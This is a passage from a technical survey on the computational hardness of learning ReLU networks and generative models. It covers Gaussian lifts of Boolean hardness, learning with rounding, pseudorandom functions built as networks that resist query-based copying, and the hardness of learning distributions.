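Daniely and Vardi then moved the problem from bits to Gaussian inputs. Their lifting construction is easiest to follow for a Boolean function f that is hard to learn from uniformly random bits and has outputs between 0 and 1. The natural Gaussian version replaces each coordinate with a bit, 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative, and then applies f. But this function jumps at 0, and a ReLU network is continuous. With unlimited weights, the network could make the jump so steep that the difference would almost never matter. To prove hardness for weights of polynomial size, Daniely and Vardi used two simple functions of one variable:

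- The ramp R(t) approximates the jump. It is 0 for t below −δ, 1 for t above δ, and linear in between.
- The penalty B(t) marks the region where the ramp may be wrong. It is 1 when |t| is at most δ and 0 when |t| is at least 2δ, with straight lines joining these values.

The lifted network is

F(z) = ReLU(f(R(z₁), …, R(z_d)) − B(z₁) − … − B(z_d)).

If every coordinate is at least δ from 0, the ramps output the correct bits. If any coordinate is closer to 0, its penalty is 1 and the network outputs 0, as long as f never exceeds 1 between the corners of the cube (if it does, a larger multiple of the penalty works). In both cases, F(z) equals ReLU(f(x) − total penalty), where x is the string of correct bits.

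So anyone with a Boolean example can turn it into a Gaussian example without knowing f. They draw the size of each coordinate from a Gaussian distribution, make it positive where the bit is 1 and negative where it is 0, and subtract the penalties from the label. Here are three ways to convert the bits (1, 0) with label 1, using δ = 0.1:

| Gaussian input | Total penalty | New label |
|---|---|---|
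| (0.7, −1.2) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.7, −0.15) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.7, −0.05) | 1 | 0 |

An efficient learner for Gaussian inputs would then solve the Boolean problem. The learner trains a copy of the network on the converted examples. To label a new bit string, one converts it and runs the copy on the result. With 100 input coordinates and δ = 0.0001, the penalty is nonzero for fewer than 2% of Gaussian inputs, so the copy's output is almost always an estimate of f. Kearns and Valiant's proof for automata, which used ciphertexts, also depends on producing labelled examples without knowing the secret.

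The ramps add one hidden layer below f, and the outer ReLU adds one above it, so a network with one hidden layer on Boolean inputs becomes a network with three hidden layers on Gaussian inputs.

### Saving a layer

Chen and colleagues removed the outer ReLU for functions that depend on the input only through a whole number with few possible values. A parity, for instance, depends only on how many of the bits in its secret set are 1. Such a function is a sum with one part for each possible count, and the penalties can switch off each part directly. This requires a network with one hidden layer that outputs 0 whenever any penalty equals 1. For two penalties s₁ and s₂ and any function ψ, the expression

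ψ(s₁, s₂) − ψ(1, s₂) − ψ(s₁, 1) + ψ(1, 1)

has this property. If s₁ = 1, the first two terms cancel and so do the last two. If ψ has one hidden layer, the whole expression does too.

The same formula for d penalties has 2^d terms. Chen and colleagues make the ramps so narrow that, almost always, at most a few penalties equal 1 at once, and they find a shorter formula that covers only these likely cases. The network's size still grows slightly faster than any polynomial in d, so they add unused inputs until the size is polynomial in the total number of inputs. The proof therefore requires the Boolean problem to be hard even for algorithms that take slightly more than polynomial time.

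Using one fewer layer also weakens the result, because hardness then begins only at inverse-polynomial errors. The shorter formula outputs 0 when all penalties are 0, as they are for nearly every Gaussian input. The hard networks are therefore non-zero on only a small fraction of inputs, though this fraction is at least an inverse polynomial in the network's size. An attacker who accepts 1% error can copy a large network of this kind by always answering 0. The original lift with three hidden layers does not have this weakness, because a learner with a mean squared error of 1/64 would predict the Boolean function with an error of at most 1/16.

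### Why parities are not enough

Chen and colleagues obtained the first general statistical query (SQ) lower bound for noiseless ReLU networks by lifting parities to such networks. An SQ algorithm with tolerance τ needs on the order of 2^d·τ² queries to tell an unknown parity of d bits from random labels, and the lift preserves this difficulty. The halving trick of Vempala and Wilmes fails on the lifted networks because any two of them agree on a large share of inputs.

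Yet these networks are easy to steal from the same random examples. In a region of inputs that the attacker can recognize, the network's output is the parity multiplied by a known, non-zero penalty. The attacker discards all examples outside this region and divides the remaining labels by the penalty. Replacing the coordinates with their signs then turns each remaining example into an exact linear equation modulo 2. Polynomially many random examples yield enough equations to recover the secret set by Gaussian elimination. Chen and colleagues call the parity-based bound "somewhat unconvincing".

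They gave a second proof based on learning with rounding (LWR), whose rounded labels give this attack no exact equations to use. The secret is a vector w of n whole numbers modulo q, and the inputs x are uniformly random vectors of the same kind. The label is w·x mod q multiplied by p/q, for some p smaller than q, then rounded to the nearest whole number and divided by p. For example, with q = 12, p = 3, w = (5, 2) and x = (3, 7), w·x is 29, which is 5 modulo 12. Multiplying by 3/12 gives 1.25, which rounds to 1, so the label is 1/3. The attacker learns only that w·x mod 12 is between 2 and 5. The LWR assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell such labels from random ones.

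LWR functions also suit the lift, because w·x is a whole number between 0 and nq² and the label depends only on that number. One hidden layer can compute the label, and the lift adds a second. Local pseudorandom generators do not produce values of this form, so the shorter lift does not work for them. LWR functions also satisfy an SQ bound, which makes them unconditionally hard for SQ algorithms. If LWR is hard, they are hard for all efficient algorithms.

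### Noise in the weights does not help

If local pseudorandom generators exist, some ReLU networks with three hidden layers remain hard to learn from Gaussian inputs even after small random changes to their weights and biases. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) proves this using smoothed analysis. An adversary chooses the weights and biases, and random Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ then changes each one. Under the same assumption, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in 1/τ and the other parameters can copy the noisy network with probability at least ¾.

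Their hard network computes ReLU(1 − the sum of several checks), each a unit in the second hidden layer. Some checks switch on when the network's input does not encode a valid tuple of positions or has a coordinate too close to a threshold. The others switch on when the generator's output bit is 1. The input to a check is at most −1 when the check should be off and at least 2 when it should be on, except in a narrow transition zone for the threshold checks.

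The noise in the proof is small enough that, with high probability, it changes no weight by more than 0.1 and no unit's input by more than ½. If all the checks are off, the output is the noisy bias, which is at least 0.9. If a check is fully on, it subtracts at least 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 from a bias of at most 1.1, so the output is 0. Someone trying to break the generator can therefore draw the bias noise themselves and label examples correctly without knowing the secret or the noise in the weights that depend on it. The threshold checks do not depend on the secret, so anyone can compute them even in the transition zone.

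A tiny amount of noise was enough to put two-hidden-layer networks in general position, as Daniely and Granot's exact query attack requires. Noise also helps an attacker with random Gaussian examples if the network has only one hidden layer. Daniely and colleagues cite an efficient algorithm by Pranjal Awasthi and others that works when the network's weight matrix is not close to degenerate, and random noise almost always ensures this. With three hidden layers, noise has the same effect on the weight matrices, but the problem stays hard even if none of them is close to degenerate. The proof does not cover noise large enough to change how the units behave.

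### A foundation in worst-case lattice problems

The hardness of LWR is less well established than that of learning with errors (LWE), a related problem with random noise. Solving LWE on random instances is as hard as solving certain lattice problems in the worst case. For a modulus q of polynomial size, the best known proof that LWR is as hard as LWE requires q to grow with the number of examples. But q also determines the size of the network, and once the network is fixed, an attacker may take any polynomial number of examples, including more than the proof allows.

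In November 2026, Qian avoided this problem by changing the rounding rule. Each input is a matrix, and multiplying it by the secret vector modulo a prime q gives a list of numbers. A fixed integer matrix mixes these numbers. Each mixed number is then divided by q and rounded down, and the label is the sum of the results modulo q. In a small version with q = 3, the mixing takes (a, b, c) to (a + c, b − a + c, c − b). If the product with the secret is (2, 0, 2), mixing gives (4, 0, 2). Dividing by 3 and rounding down gives (1, 0, 0), so the label is 1.

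Qian's proof converts noisy LWE equations into examples with exact labels. It applies random linear maps, chosen without knowing the errors, to make the errors almost uniform over the vectors with label 0. Every vector is the sum of one such error and a known shift that sets the label. Rounding therefore removes the error, and the same q works for any polynomial number of examples. A computer-checked proof covers the reduction from worst-case lattice problems to this new rounding problem.

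A network with two hidden layers can compute Qian's labels. The first layer rounds the mixed numbers, and the second reduces their sum modulo q. If the lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, no efficient learner, even a quantum one, can reach a mean squared error of 1/100 when the labels are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The error is constant, unlike in Chen and colleagues' result for two layers, but the inputs come from a uniform grid of whole numbers instead of a Gaussian distribution. Qian's formulas also give enormous networks, with more than 10^101 inputs even for a secret of two numbers, though Qian expects a finer analysis to reduce the sizes.

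The table lists the results for noiseless outputs and the earlier result for noisy outputs. "All efficient" includes learners whose copies are not neural networks.

| Hidden layers | Random inputs | Algorithms ruled out | Assumption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gaussian | Correlational SQ | – | Goel and colleagues |
| 1 | Gaussian, noisy outputs | All efficient | Continuous LWE | *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* |
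| 1 | Uniform bits | All efficient | LWR | Chen and colleagues |
| 2 | Gaussian | SQ | – | Chen and colleagues |
| 2 | Gaussian | All efficient | LWR, against slightly more than polynomial time | Chen and colleagues |
| 2 | Uniform grid | All efficient, including quantum | Worst-case lattice problems | Qian |
| 3 | Gaussian | All efficient | Local pseudorandom generators | Daniely and Vardi |
| 3, with noisy weights | Gaussian | All efficient | Local pseudorandom generators | Daniely and colleagues |

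### One hidden layer with and without queries

The algorithm of Chen, Klivans and Meka uses chosen queries to copy any network with one hidden layer to a small error on Gaussian inputs. In 2022 it was still unknown whether an efficient algorithm could learn all such networks from random Gaussian examples. The best general method that Chen and colleagues listed then took time k^poly(k/ε)·poly(d) for k hidden units, input dimension d and error ε, which is polynomial in d but exponential in k. If all the output coefficients are positive, the best time was (k/ε)^(log² k)·poly(d/ε), which is still more than polynomial in k.

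Polynomial-time algorithms such as Awasthi's need assumptions about the weights to rule out hard cases like Goel and colleagues' networks. Each of those networks has 2^k weight vectors in only k dimensions, so the vectors are far from linearly independent, and half of the output coefficients are negative.

If learning with rounding (LWR) is hard, no efficient learner can copy even ReLU networks with one hidden layer from labelled examples whose inputs are uniformly random bits. This is because writing each number modulo q in binary turns an LWR input into a string of bits, and w·x is still a linear function of those bits.

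The same network is much easier to copy for an attacker who can query it on real numbers. All the network's hidden units receive the same weighted sum of the inputs, so a single gradient, measured where the output is changing, gives the secret weights up to scale. The known proofs that networks can be hard to copy even for this attacker use pseudorandom functions and more hidden layers.

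## Why pseudorandom functions make some networks unlearnable even with chosen queries

A pseudorandom function (PRF) has to withstand an attacker who can query it on any inputs. Alan Turing described the idea informally long before cryptographers defined it. He wrote a small program for a computer in Manchester that took any sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for an untried number. *Pseudorandom Functions*, a survey by Bogdanov and Rosen, opens with this challenge. If a neural network can compute a PRF, no efficient attacker can copy it, even roughly, by querying it.

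### The distinguishing game

The definition uses a game between a server and a distinguisher, an algorithm that sends queries and then says "yes" or "no". The server secretly does one of two things. Either it draws a random key s and answers every query with the keyed function F_s, or it answers with a function drawn at random from all functions on k-bit inputs. In the second case, it can simply toss a coin for each new input and remember the result. The distinguisher's advantage is

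|Pr["yes" when the server uses F_s] − Pr["yes" when the server uses a random function]|.

The family is pseudorandom if F_s(x) is easy to compute from s and x, and every polynomial-time distinguisher has a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in the key length.

Parities fail this test. If x + y is the bit-by-bit sum of two strings modulo 2, a parity's value on x + y always equals the sum of its values on x and y modulo 2. A distinguisher can query x, y and x + y and output "yes" if the three answers satisfy this rule. A parity always satisfies it and a random function does so half the time, so the distinguisher's advantage is ½.

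The learning-with-rounding functions from the previous section fail as PRFs after a single query, because the all-zeros input gives 0 under every key. If learning with rounding is hard, they are still weak PRFs, which only have to look random on random inputs. In both examples, the distinguisher succeeds without finding the key or predicting any new value of the secret function, so resisting every distinguisher is a stricter requirement than resisting every thief.

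### From a learner to a distinguisher

As Servedio recounts, Valiant already pointed out in 1984 that PRFs are impossible to learn efficiently. Suppose a learner makes at most t queries to F_s and then predicts F_s(x) correctly at a random input x with probability at least ½ + ε. The following distinguisher uses the learner as a subroutine:

1. Run the learner and pass its queries on to the server.
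2. Draw a random input x and ask the learner to predict the answer.
3. Query the server on x, and say "yes" if the prediction was right.

If the server uses F_s, the distinguisher outputs "yes" with probability at least ½ + ε. If the server uses a random function and the learner has not queried x, the value at x is a coin toss independent of what the learner has seen, so the prediction is right with probability exactly ½. The chance that the learner queried x is at most t/2^k, so the distinguisher's advantage is at least ε − t/2^k.

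For 64-bit inputs and a million queries, t/2^k is about 5 × 10^−14. A learner that is right 51% of the time therefore gives an advantage of almost exactly 0.01. Testing the same copy on many fresh inputs makes the difference unmistakable:

| Copy's accuracy on F_s | Test inputs | Right on F_s, on average | Right on a random function, on average | Say "yes" from | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
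| 99% | 100 | 99 | 50 | 80 right | Below one in a billion |
| 51% | 100,000 | 51,000 | 50,000 | 50,500 right | Below one in a thousand |

The distinguisher uses only the copy's outputs, so the argument also covers improper learners. It covers very poor copies too, since the distinguisher only needs accuracy noticeably above one half.

A partial converse also holds. *Beyond Natural Proofs* (2019) restates a theorem of Igor Oliveira and Rahul Santhanam that if a circuit class contains no PRFs, then for any ε > 0, circuits of size 2^(n^ε) can approximately learn every polynomial-size member of the class from queries. PRFs are therefore essentially the only obstacle to learning with queries in subexponential size. The theorem does not guarantee a polynomial-time learner, so a class without PRFs could still be hard in the sense used here.

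### Growing a function from a generator

In 1984 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined pseudorandom functions (PRFs) and built one from a pseudorandom generator G, which turns a random seed s into two strings, G₀(s) and G₁(s), each as long as s. No efficient algorithm can distinguish this pair from two independent random strings.

Their construction labels the nodes of a binary tree. The root's label is the key s. If a node has label v, its left child has label G₀(v) and its right child has label G₁(v). The input gives directions from the root, left for each 0 and right for each 1, and the output is the label of the leaf at the end of the path. For example, F_s(010) = G₀(G₁(G₀(s))).

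To see the steps, take a toy generator with two-bit seeds:

| Seed | G₀ | G₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10 | 01 |
| 01 | 11 | 00 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 |
| 11 | 00 | 10 |

With key 01 and input 010, the path goes left to 11, right to 10 and left to 01, so the output is 01. A tree for 128-bit inputs has 2^128 leaves, but computing any one leaf's label takes only 128 calls to G.

The security proof replaces the labels with random strings, one level at a time. The root's label is random, so its children's labels look like two random strings. If they were random, their own children's labels would look random too, and so on down to the leaves. A distinguisher that makes q queries involves at most q nodes on each level. If no efficient algorithm has an advantage above ε against a single output of G, the distinguisher's advantage against the whole function is at most about k·q·ε. With 128-bit inputs, a million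 queries and ε = 2^−80, this is about 10^−16.

Any one-way function is enough to build a suitable generator, so PRFs exist exactly when one-way functions do.

### Collapsing the path into a few layers

The tree is a poor fit for a shallow network because the calls to G must run one after another. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold found a version that computes the whole path with one formula. It uses a group of prime order in which every element is a power of some element g. The decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption is that no efficient algorithm given g^a and g^b, for random a and b, can tell g^(ab) from a random element of the group.

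In their tree, the root's label is g^(a₀). At level i, a 0 leaves the label unchanged and a 1 raises it to a secret power a_i. Raising to several powers in turn is the same as raising once to their product, so the output is

F(x) = g^(a₀ · a₁^x₁ · … · a_k^x_k).

For instance, the powers of 2 modulo 23 form a group of order 11. Let the key be a₀ = 3, a₁ = 5, a₂ = 4 and a₃ = 2. For input 101, the exponent is 3·5·2 = 30, which is 8 modulo 11, so the output is 2^8 mod 23 = 256 mod 23 = 3.

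Threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their input bits reaches a threshold, can carry out these multiplications in a constant number of layers. Matthias Krause and Stefan Lucks later gave a DDH-based PRF that needs only four layers of gates.

Abhishek Banerjee, Chris Peikert and Alon Rosen built a lattice version of this product. Their key consists of a vector modulo q and one matrix with small entries for each input bit. The function multiplies the vector by the matrices whose input bits are 1 and rounds the result coarsely. In the proof, they add a small random error after every multiplication. If learning with errors (LWE) is hard, the noisy products look random. The noisy and exact products almost always round to the same value, so the exact function looks random too.

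But the errors grow with each multiplication. For 128 matrices of size 500 × 500 with entries up to 10, the proof's bound on the total error has 475 digits, and q must be even larger. LWE is a stronger assumption when q is this large compared with the noise. According to Ding and colleagues, the constant-depth version also relies on ring-LWE, a more structured variant of LWE.

### Turning the function into a network

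Two ReLUs can replace a threshold gate with whole-number weights. If the gate outputs 1 when its weighted sum z is at least T, then

ReLU(z − T + 1) − ReLU(z − T)

has the same output for every whole number z. For the majority of three bits, T is 2, and sums of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 0, 0, 1 and 1. The next layer's weights can take care of the subtraction, so L layers of gates become L hidden layers.

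This network computes a PRF on bits, but an attacker may also query it on other real numbers, and those outputs could reveal its weights. Chen and colleagues prevent this with a lift that Daniely and Vardi had used for learning from random examples. The lifted network F depends on the PRF f only through f's value on the signs of the input's coordinates.

Anyone who can query f on bits can therefore answer any real-valued query to F. They turn the signs of the query into bits, query f once on those bits, subtract the penalty, and apply the ReLU. They can compute the penalty themselves because it does not depend on the key. With the penalty function used earlier and δ = 0.1, the query (−0.3, 0.12) has bits (0, 1) and a penalty of 0.8, so the answer is 0.2 if f(0, 1) = 1 and 0 if f(0, 1) = 0.

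Real-valued inputs thus give the attacker no more information about the key than binary inputs do. If the attacker keeps the signs of all coordinates fixed, every answer depends on the key only through the same bit. Attacks on networks with one hidden layer recover secret weights from the kinks in the output. Here the public penalty fixes every place where a kink can appear, and the secret bit determines only whether the kinks appear.

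The theorem of Chen and colleagues assumes that polynomial-size ReLU networks with L hidden layers can compute a family of PRFs from d bits to one bit. It concludes that no efficient learner can copy all polynomial-size ReLU networks f with L + 2 hidden layers and d real inputs. More precisely, no efficient learner with query access to f can output a function h with

E[(h(z) − f(z))²] ≤ 1/16,

where the coordinates of z are independent standard Gaussians. The same proof works for any symmetric distribution with independent coordinates that rarely fall very close to a single value.

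An error of 1/16 is a modest target. Since a PRF outputs 0 and 1 about equally often, always answering ½ gives an error of about ¼. A copy with an error of 1/16 can be off by ½ or more on at most a quarter of inputs. The penalty is almost always 0, so rounding the copy's outputs to 0 or 1 predicts the PRF correctly on about three quarters of random bit strings. Valiant's argument turns this predictor into a distinguisher.

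### Between one hidden layer and six

With the four-layer PRF from DDH, the theorem shows that networks with six hidden layers are hard to learn. Deeper networks are hard too, because extra layers can pass values along unchanged. Servedio describes another PRF, by Naor and Reingold, that five layers of majority gates can compute and that is secure if factoring is hard. With this PRF, the theorem shows that networks with seven hidden layers are hard to learn. For the lattice PRFs, Chen and colleagues state only that some constant number of layers is enough.

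For networks with one hidden layer, the algorithm of Chen, Klivans and Meka makes a copy that is accurate on Gaussian inputs in polynomial time. In 2022, Chen and colleagues left open the case of two to five hidden layers. Daniely and Granot's algorithm covers many, but not all, networks with two hidden layers.

Lowering the number of hidden layers from six to five with this theorem would require a PRF that networks with three hidden layers can compute on bits. A PRF computed by three layers of threshold gates would suffice, but whether one exists is a longstanding open question in circuit complexity. Dan Boneh, Yuval Ishai and others have proposed a candidate with three layers of gates, some of which count their inputs modulo a fixed number. One layer of ReLUs can compute such a gate because the gate's output depends only on a whole-number sum. If the candidate is secure, networks with five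 hidden layers are hard to learn, but its security rests on assumptions that are newer and less widely believed than DDH.

Anyone trying to extend the algorithms beyond one hidden layer faces the same question of whether three layers of threshold gates can compute a PRF. By the theorem, an efficient query learner for five hidden layers would break every such PRF, so the answer would be no. Bogdanov and Rosen explain that this learner would also provide an efficient test that separates functions with small circuits from random functions. Many proofs that small circuits cannot compute some function contain such a test, so the learning algorithm may be as hard to find as a new result about the limits of circuits.

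### Logarithmic depth from weaker assumptions

If the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length, PRFs can rest on weaker assumptions. In 2026 Ding and colleagues constructed PRFs that circuits of logarithmic depth with two-input gates can compute, from any one of three standard assumptions:

- **Learning with errors**, with a modulus only polynomially larger than the noise. Earlier lattice PRFs of such low depth needed ring-LWE and a much larger ratio.
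- **Learning parity with noise (LPN)**, the problem of telling noisy linear equations modulo 2 from random ones. Earlier constructions needed more structured versions of it.
- **The computational Diffie–Hellman (CDH) assumption**, which says that computing g^(ab) from g^a and g^b is hard. DDH says that even recognizing g^(ab) is hard. Anyone who can compute it can also recognize it, so CDH is at least as safe an assumption.

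The construction is a modified tree that uses a weak PRF instead of a generator. Each node has λ children, where λ is the length of the root's label. To label the j-th child, the function evaluates the weak PRF on a random string r_j, using the parent's label as the key. The strings r_j are part of the overall secret key. Each level uses about log λ bits of the input, so the tree needs very few levels.

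Even so, if every level had depth log λ, the total would grow slightly faster than a logarithm. Ding and colleagues therefore make each label only as long as the square root of the one above, so the lengths are λ, λ^½, λ^¼ and so on. The depth of a level is proportional to the logarithm of its label length, which halves each time. The total is proportional to

log λ · (1 + ½ + ¼ + …),

which is less than 2·log λ.

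The short labels near the bottom make the security proof harder, because the weak PRF is assumed secure only against attackers whose running time is polynomial in the label length, and an attacker running in time polynomial in λ exceeds that limit there. The proof therefore relies on the weak PRF only near the top. A secret hash of the input sends different queries along random paths, which usually separate within a constant number of levels. After that, each query has its own random-looking label, and the remaining levels only have to turn a uniformly random label into a uniformly random output. XORing a secret random pad into every step guarantees this without any assumption. To handle paths that fail to separate, the final function XORs the outputs of several independent trees.

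The method turns any weak pseudorandom function (PRF) of logarithmic depth into a full PRF of logarithmic depth. If a class contains a weak PRF, it is hard to learn from uniformly random examples. For circuits of logarithmic depth, a weak PRF therefore also implies that the class is hard to learn with chosen queries.

AND, OR and NOT gates are simple threshold gates, so these PRFs become ReLU networks in the same way as before. After the lift, the networks have on the order of log d hidden layers for d inputs. The hardness of networks this deep no longer depends on DDH or on LWE with an enormous modulus. But this depth grows with d, so the new PRFs do not improve the result for six hidden layers. The method also preserves depth only if that depth is at least logarithmic, so it cannot turn Qian's constant-depth weak PRF, built from worst-case lattice problems, into a constant-depth PRF that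 resists chosen queries.

### What a quantum computer would break

Peter Shor's quantum algorithms factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms in polynomial time. An attacker who sees g^a can use the discrete logarithm algorithm to find a, then raise g^b to that power and recognize g^(ab). A large enough quantum computer would break DDH, CDH and factoring, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Circuits for the PRF | Hidden layers in the hard networks | Broken by Shor's algorithms |
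|---|---|---|---|
| DDH | 4 threshold layers | 6 | Yes |
| Factoring | 5 majority layers | 7 | Yes |
| Ring-LWE, very large modulus | Constant number of threshold layers | A larger constant | No |
| LWE, polynomial modulus-to-noise ratio | Logarithmic depth | Order of log d | No |
| LPN | Logarithmic depth | Order of log d | No |
| CDH | Logarithmic depth | Order of log d | Yes |

Networks with six hidden layers might still be hard to learn for an attacker with a quantum computer, but the proof from DDH would no longer apply. The lattice PRFs would then give the best remaining result for a constant number of layers.

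Researchers believe LWE is hard because years of attempts to solve it have failed. In 2017 Bogdanov and Rosen reported that the known classical attacks take nearly exponential time and that no known quantum algorithm was significantly faster. More recently, Qian started from the assumption that the underlying lattice problems are hard for quantum computers.

Qian also describes a result by Srinivasan Arunachalam, Alex Grilo and Aarthi Sundaram about attackers who can make quantum queries, which combine many inputs in one request. If ring-LWE is hard for quantum computers, even these attackers cannot efficiently learn constant-depth threshold circuits when the inputs are uniformly random bits.

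## Generative models: when samples are not enough to learn the distribution

A generative model turns random numbers hidden from its users into an output such as an image or a sentence, so each run gives a different result. The attacker is therefore trying to learn a probability distribution instead of a function. Unless the model also accepts prompts, the attacker cannot choose inputs and sees only independent samples.

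Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994), in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, defined two kinds of copy:

- A generator takes random bits and produces samples whose distribution is close to the target's.
- An evaluator takes a possible output y and returns approximately the probability that the target produces y.

An attacker needs a generator to resell the model's output, but an evaluator to judge whether a given text likely came from the model.

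Kearns and colleagues measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the target D gives y the probability D(y) and the copy gives it C(y), the divergence is the sum over all y of

D(y)·log₂(D(y)/C(y)).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the target's outputs with a code designed for the copy. Most later results use total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outputs.

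With unlimited computing time, an attacker could turn a copy that generates outputs into one that evaluates their probabilities, or the reverse. The attacker can estimate the probability of an output y by running the generator many times and counting how often y appears. With an evaluator, the attacker can generate outputs by proposing random ones and accepting each with a chance proportional to its probability. Both conversions can take exponential time, so an efficient attacker may be able to build one kind of copy but not the other.

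### Samples without probabilities, and the reverse

Kearns and colleagues studied sources in which each output bit is the OR of at most k hidden random bits. Running such a source is easy, but computing the probability of a given output is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, even for k = 3. An attacker can recover the exact wiring from samples, in polynomial time for any fixed k. For example, an output bit with two hidden inputs is 0 a quarter of the time. Two such bits are both 0 with probability 1/16 if they share no inputs, 1/8 if they share one and 1/4 if they share both. The attacker can use frequencies like these to work out how all the inputs overlap. This gives the attacker a perfect generator but still no way to compute the probabilities. If the gates compute parities instead, Gaussian elimination gives both a generator and a way to compute the probabilities.

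Naor (1996), in *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, found a class with the opposite property, where an attacker can efficiently learn an evaluator but cannot feasibly find a generator. For example, suppose a digital signature scheme gives every n-bit message exactly one valid signature, and the source outputs a random message, its signature and the public key. A single sample gives the attacker the public key and therefore a perfect evaluator, because the probability of an output is 2^−n if the signature is valid and 0 otherwise. A generator would have to forge signatures on new messages, which is infeasible if the scheme is secure.

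### A source built from a pseudorandom function

Kearns and colleagues also proved that, if one-way functions exist, some sources are hard to copy in both ways. In their example, the source draws a random n-bit string x and outputs the pair (x, F(x)), where F is a pseudorandom function (PRF) with a secret key and n-bit outputs. The owner can run it quickly.

An evaluator would break the PRF because it would tend to give (x, F(x)) a much higher probability than x paired with a random string. If a generator's divergence from the source is at most ℓ bits, then with probability at least 1/(5n·2^ℓ) it produces a correct pair that was not among the attacker's samples. For n = 128 and ℓ = 1, this bound is 1/1,280. A distinguisher can run the generator and query F on the new x to check the pair, which would almost never be correct if F were truly random.

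Replaying stored samples does not count as copying. A program that stores a million pairs and outputs one of them at random never produces an incorrect pair, but it gives every other pair probability 0. Its KL divergence from the source is infinite, and its total variation distance is almost 1. The definition applies to the finished copy, with its stored samples fixed. If it averaged over all the sample sets the attacker might have received, a program that replayed a single sample would count as a perfect copy.

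The proof still rules out evaluators if we assume only a weak PRF, which looks random on random inputs. If outputs are one bit, an evaluator could predict F(x) at a random x by comparing the probabilities of (x, 0) and (x, 1), which would break the weak PRF. The argument doesn't extend to generators, because a generator chooses x itself. Checking its pair requires a query on that x, and the security of a weak PRF doesn't cover such queries.

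Producing correct pairs can also be easier than labelling given inputs. *The Complexity of Distributions* (2010) illustrates this with the source (x, parity of x). From random bits r₁, …, r_n, it outputs

r₁, r₁ + r₂, r₂ + r₃, …, r_(n−1) + r_n, r_n,

where all sums are modulo 2. The first n bits are uniformly random, and every r except r_n cancels when we add them up, so the last bit is their parity. Each output bit depends on at most two random bits, whereas the parity of a given x depends on all n of its bits.

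Xiao (2010), in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, proved more generally that if some class of functions is hard to learn from labelled examples whose inputs are efficient to generate, then learning a generator is hard for another, possibly richer class. Hiroka, Hsieh and Morimae (2025), in *Hardness of Quantum Distribution Learning and Quantum Cryptography*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if some class of polynomial-time sources is hard to learn on average, with error measured in total variation distance. This holds whether the copy may take any form or must belong to the target's class.

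In *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models*, Risteski and Vuong (2026) point out a weakness in using the PRF source as an example. A program that outputs 2n uniformly random bits is almost as far from the source as possible in total variation, but no efficient test based on samples can tell the two apart. A thief could therefore sell random strings in place of the source's outputs, and customers would have no way to check them.

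### Copies that have to store their samples

Storing samples can help if the attacker can transform them into new ones. Kearns and colleagues describe a source that publishes a number N, the product of two secret primes. With probability r it outputs a random square modulo N, and otherwise a random non-square of a type believed to be hard to distinguish from squares without the primes.

The attacker's generator picks a stored sample and multiplies it by the square of a random number, which turns squares into new squares and non-squares into new non-squares. For N = 77, multiplying the stored square 4 by 3² gives 36, which is 6². The generator produces new values with nearly the right proportion of squares, although the attacker can't tell which values are squares. An evaluator would have to distinguish squares from non-squares, so building one is infeasible if the assumption holds.

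Halving the error in r takes about four times as many stored samples. Kearns and colleagues conjectured that no efficient method produces a much smaller copy. Naor proved that for some distributions, the size of any learned copy must grow in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. But for functions learned from random examples under arbitrary distributions, a copy whose size grows with log(1/ε) is always enough.

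### Hidden Markov models and noisy parity

A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol from each. Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Learning Nonsingular Phylogenies and Hidden Markov Models*, adapted a proof by Kearns and colleagues to show that four states are enough to encode a noisy parity. The model emits n − 1 uniformly random bits, then the parity of the bits at positions in a secret set S, flipped with some fixed probability. Each hidden state records the last bit emitted and the running parity. The transition probabilities may differ between steps, so the model can update the parity only at positions in S. If S = {1, 3} and the output begins 1, 1, 1, the running parity goes from 1 to 1 to 0.

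With an accurate evaluator, one could find the parity of a random string x by comparing probabilities in the same way as for the weak PRF. Hidden Markov models are therefore hard to learn with an evaluator if parities are hard to learn from noisy random examples. Finding a copy that is itself a hidden Markov model is at least as hard, because its probabilities are easy to compute, so it would serve as an evaluator.

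The proof does not rule out other generators. Adding two samples bit by bit modulo 2 gives a new string whose last bit is still a noisy parity of the rest. If the original noise rate is 10%, the new one is 18%, so an attacker who knows nothing about S can produce new pairs that are right 82% of the time. The argument about new correct pairs therefore fails here. However, this method does not give an accurate generator, because each further addition increases the noise.

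Mossel and Roch traced the difficulty to the transition matrices. In the parity model, the next state depends on the running parity but not on the last emitted bit, so pairs of rows are identical and the determinant is 0. Their algorithm learns a model in polynomial time, to any small total variation distance, if no state is too rare and every matrix in the model, including those that link states to symbols, has a determinant of at least an inverse polynomial in n. The algorithm computes eigenvectors from the joint frequencies of three observations at a time. This requires inverting a matrix, so it fails when the determinant is 0.

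### Gaussian noise through one hidden layer

Many neural generators feed Gaussian noise into a network and output the result. If the network has no hidden layer, so that each output is max(0, z) for a weighted sum z of the noise, efficient algorithms can learn the distribution from samples. In *Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard*, Chen, Li and Li (2022) proved that statistical query (SQ) algorithms cannot efficiently learn the distributions generated by networks with just one hidden layer.

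Their theorem covers networks with d Gaussian inputs and weights polynomial in d, in which each output coordinate uses only O(log d/log log d) hidden ReLU units. To get within some constant total variation distance of every such distribution, an SQ algorithm needs at least

d^Ω(log d/log log d)

requests, even if the error in each answer is as small as d^−Ω(log d/log log d). The result needs no unproved assumption and covers copies of any form. Earlier bounds for this problem came from labelled examples and needed two hidden layers with polynomially many units.

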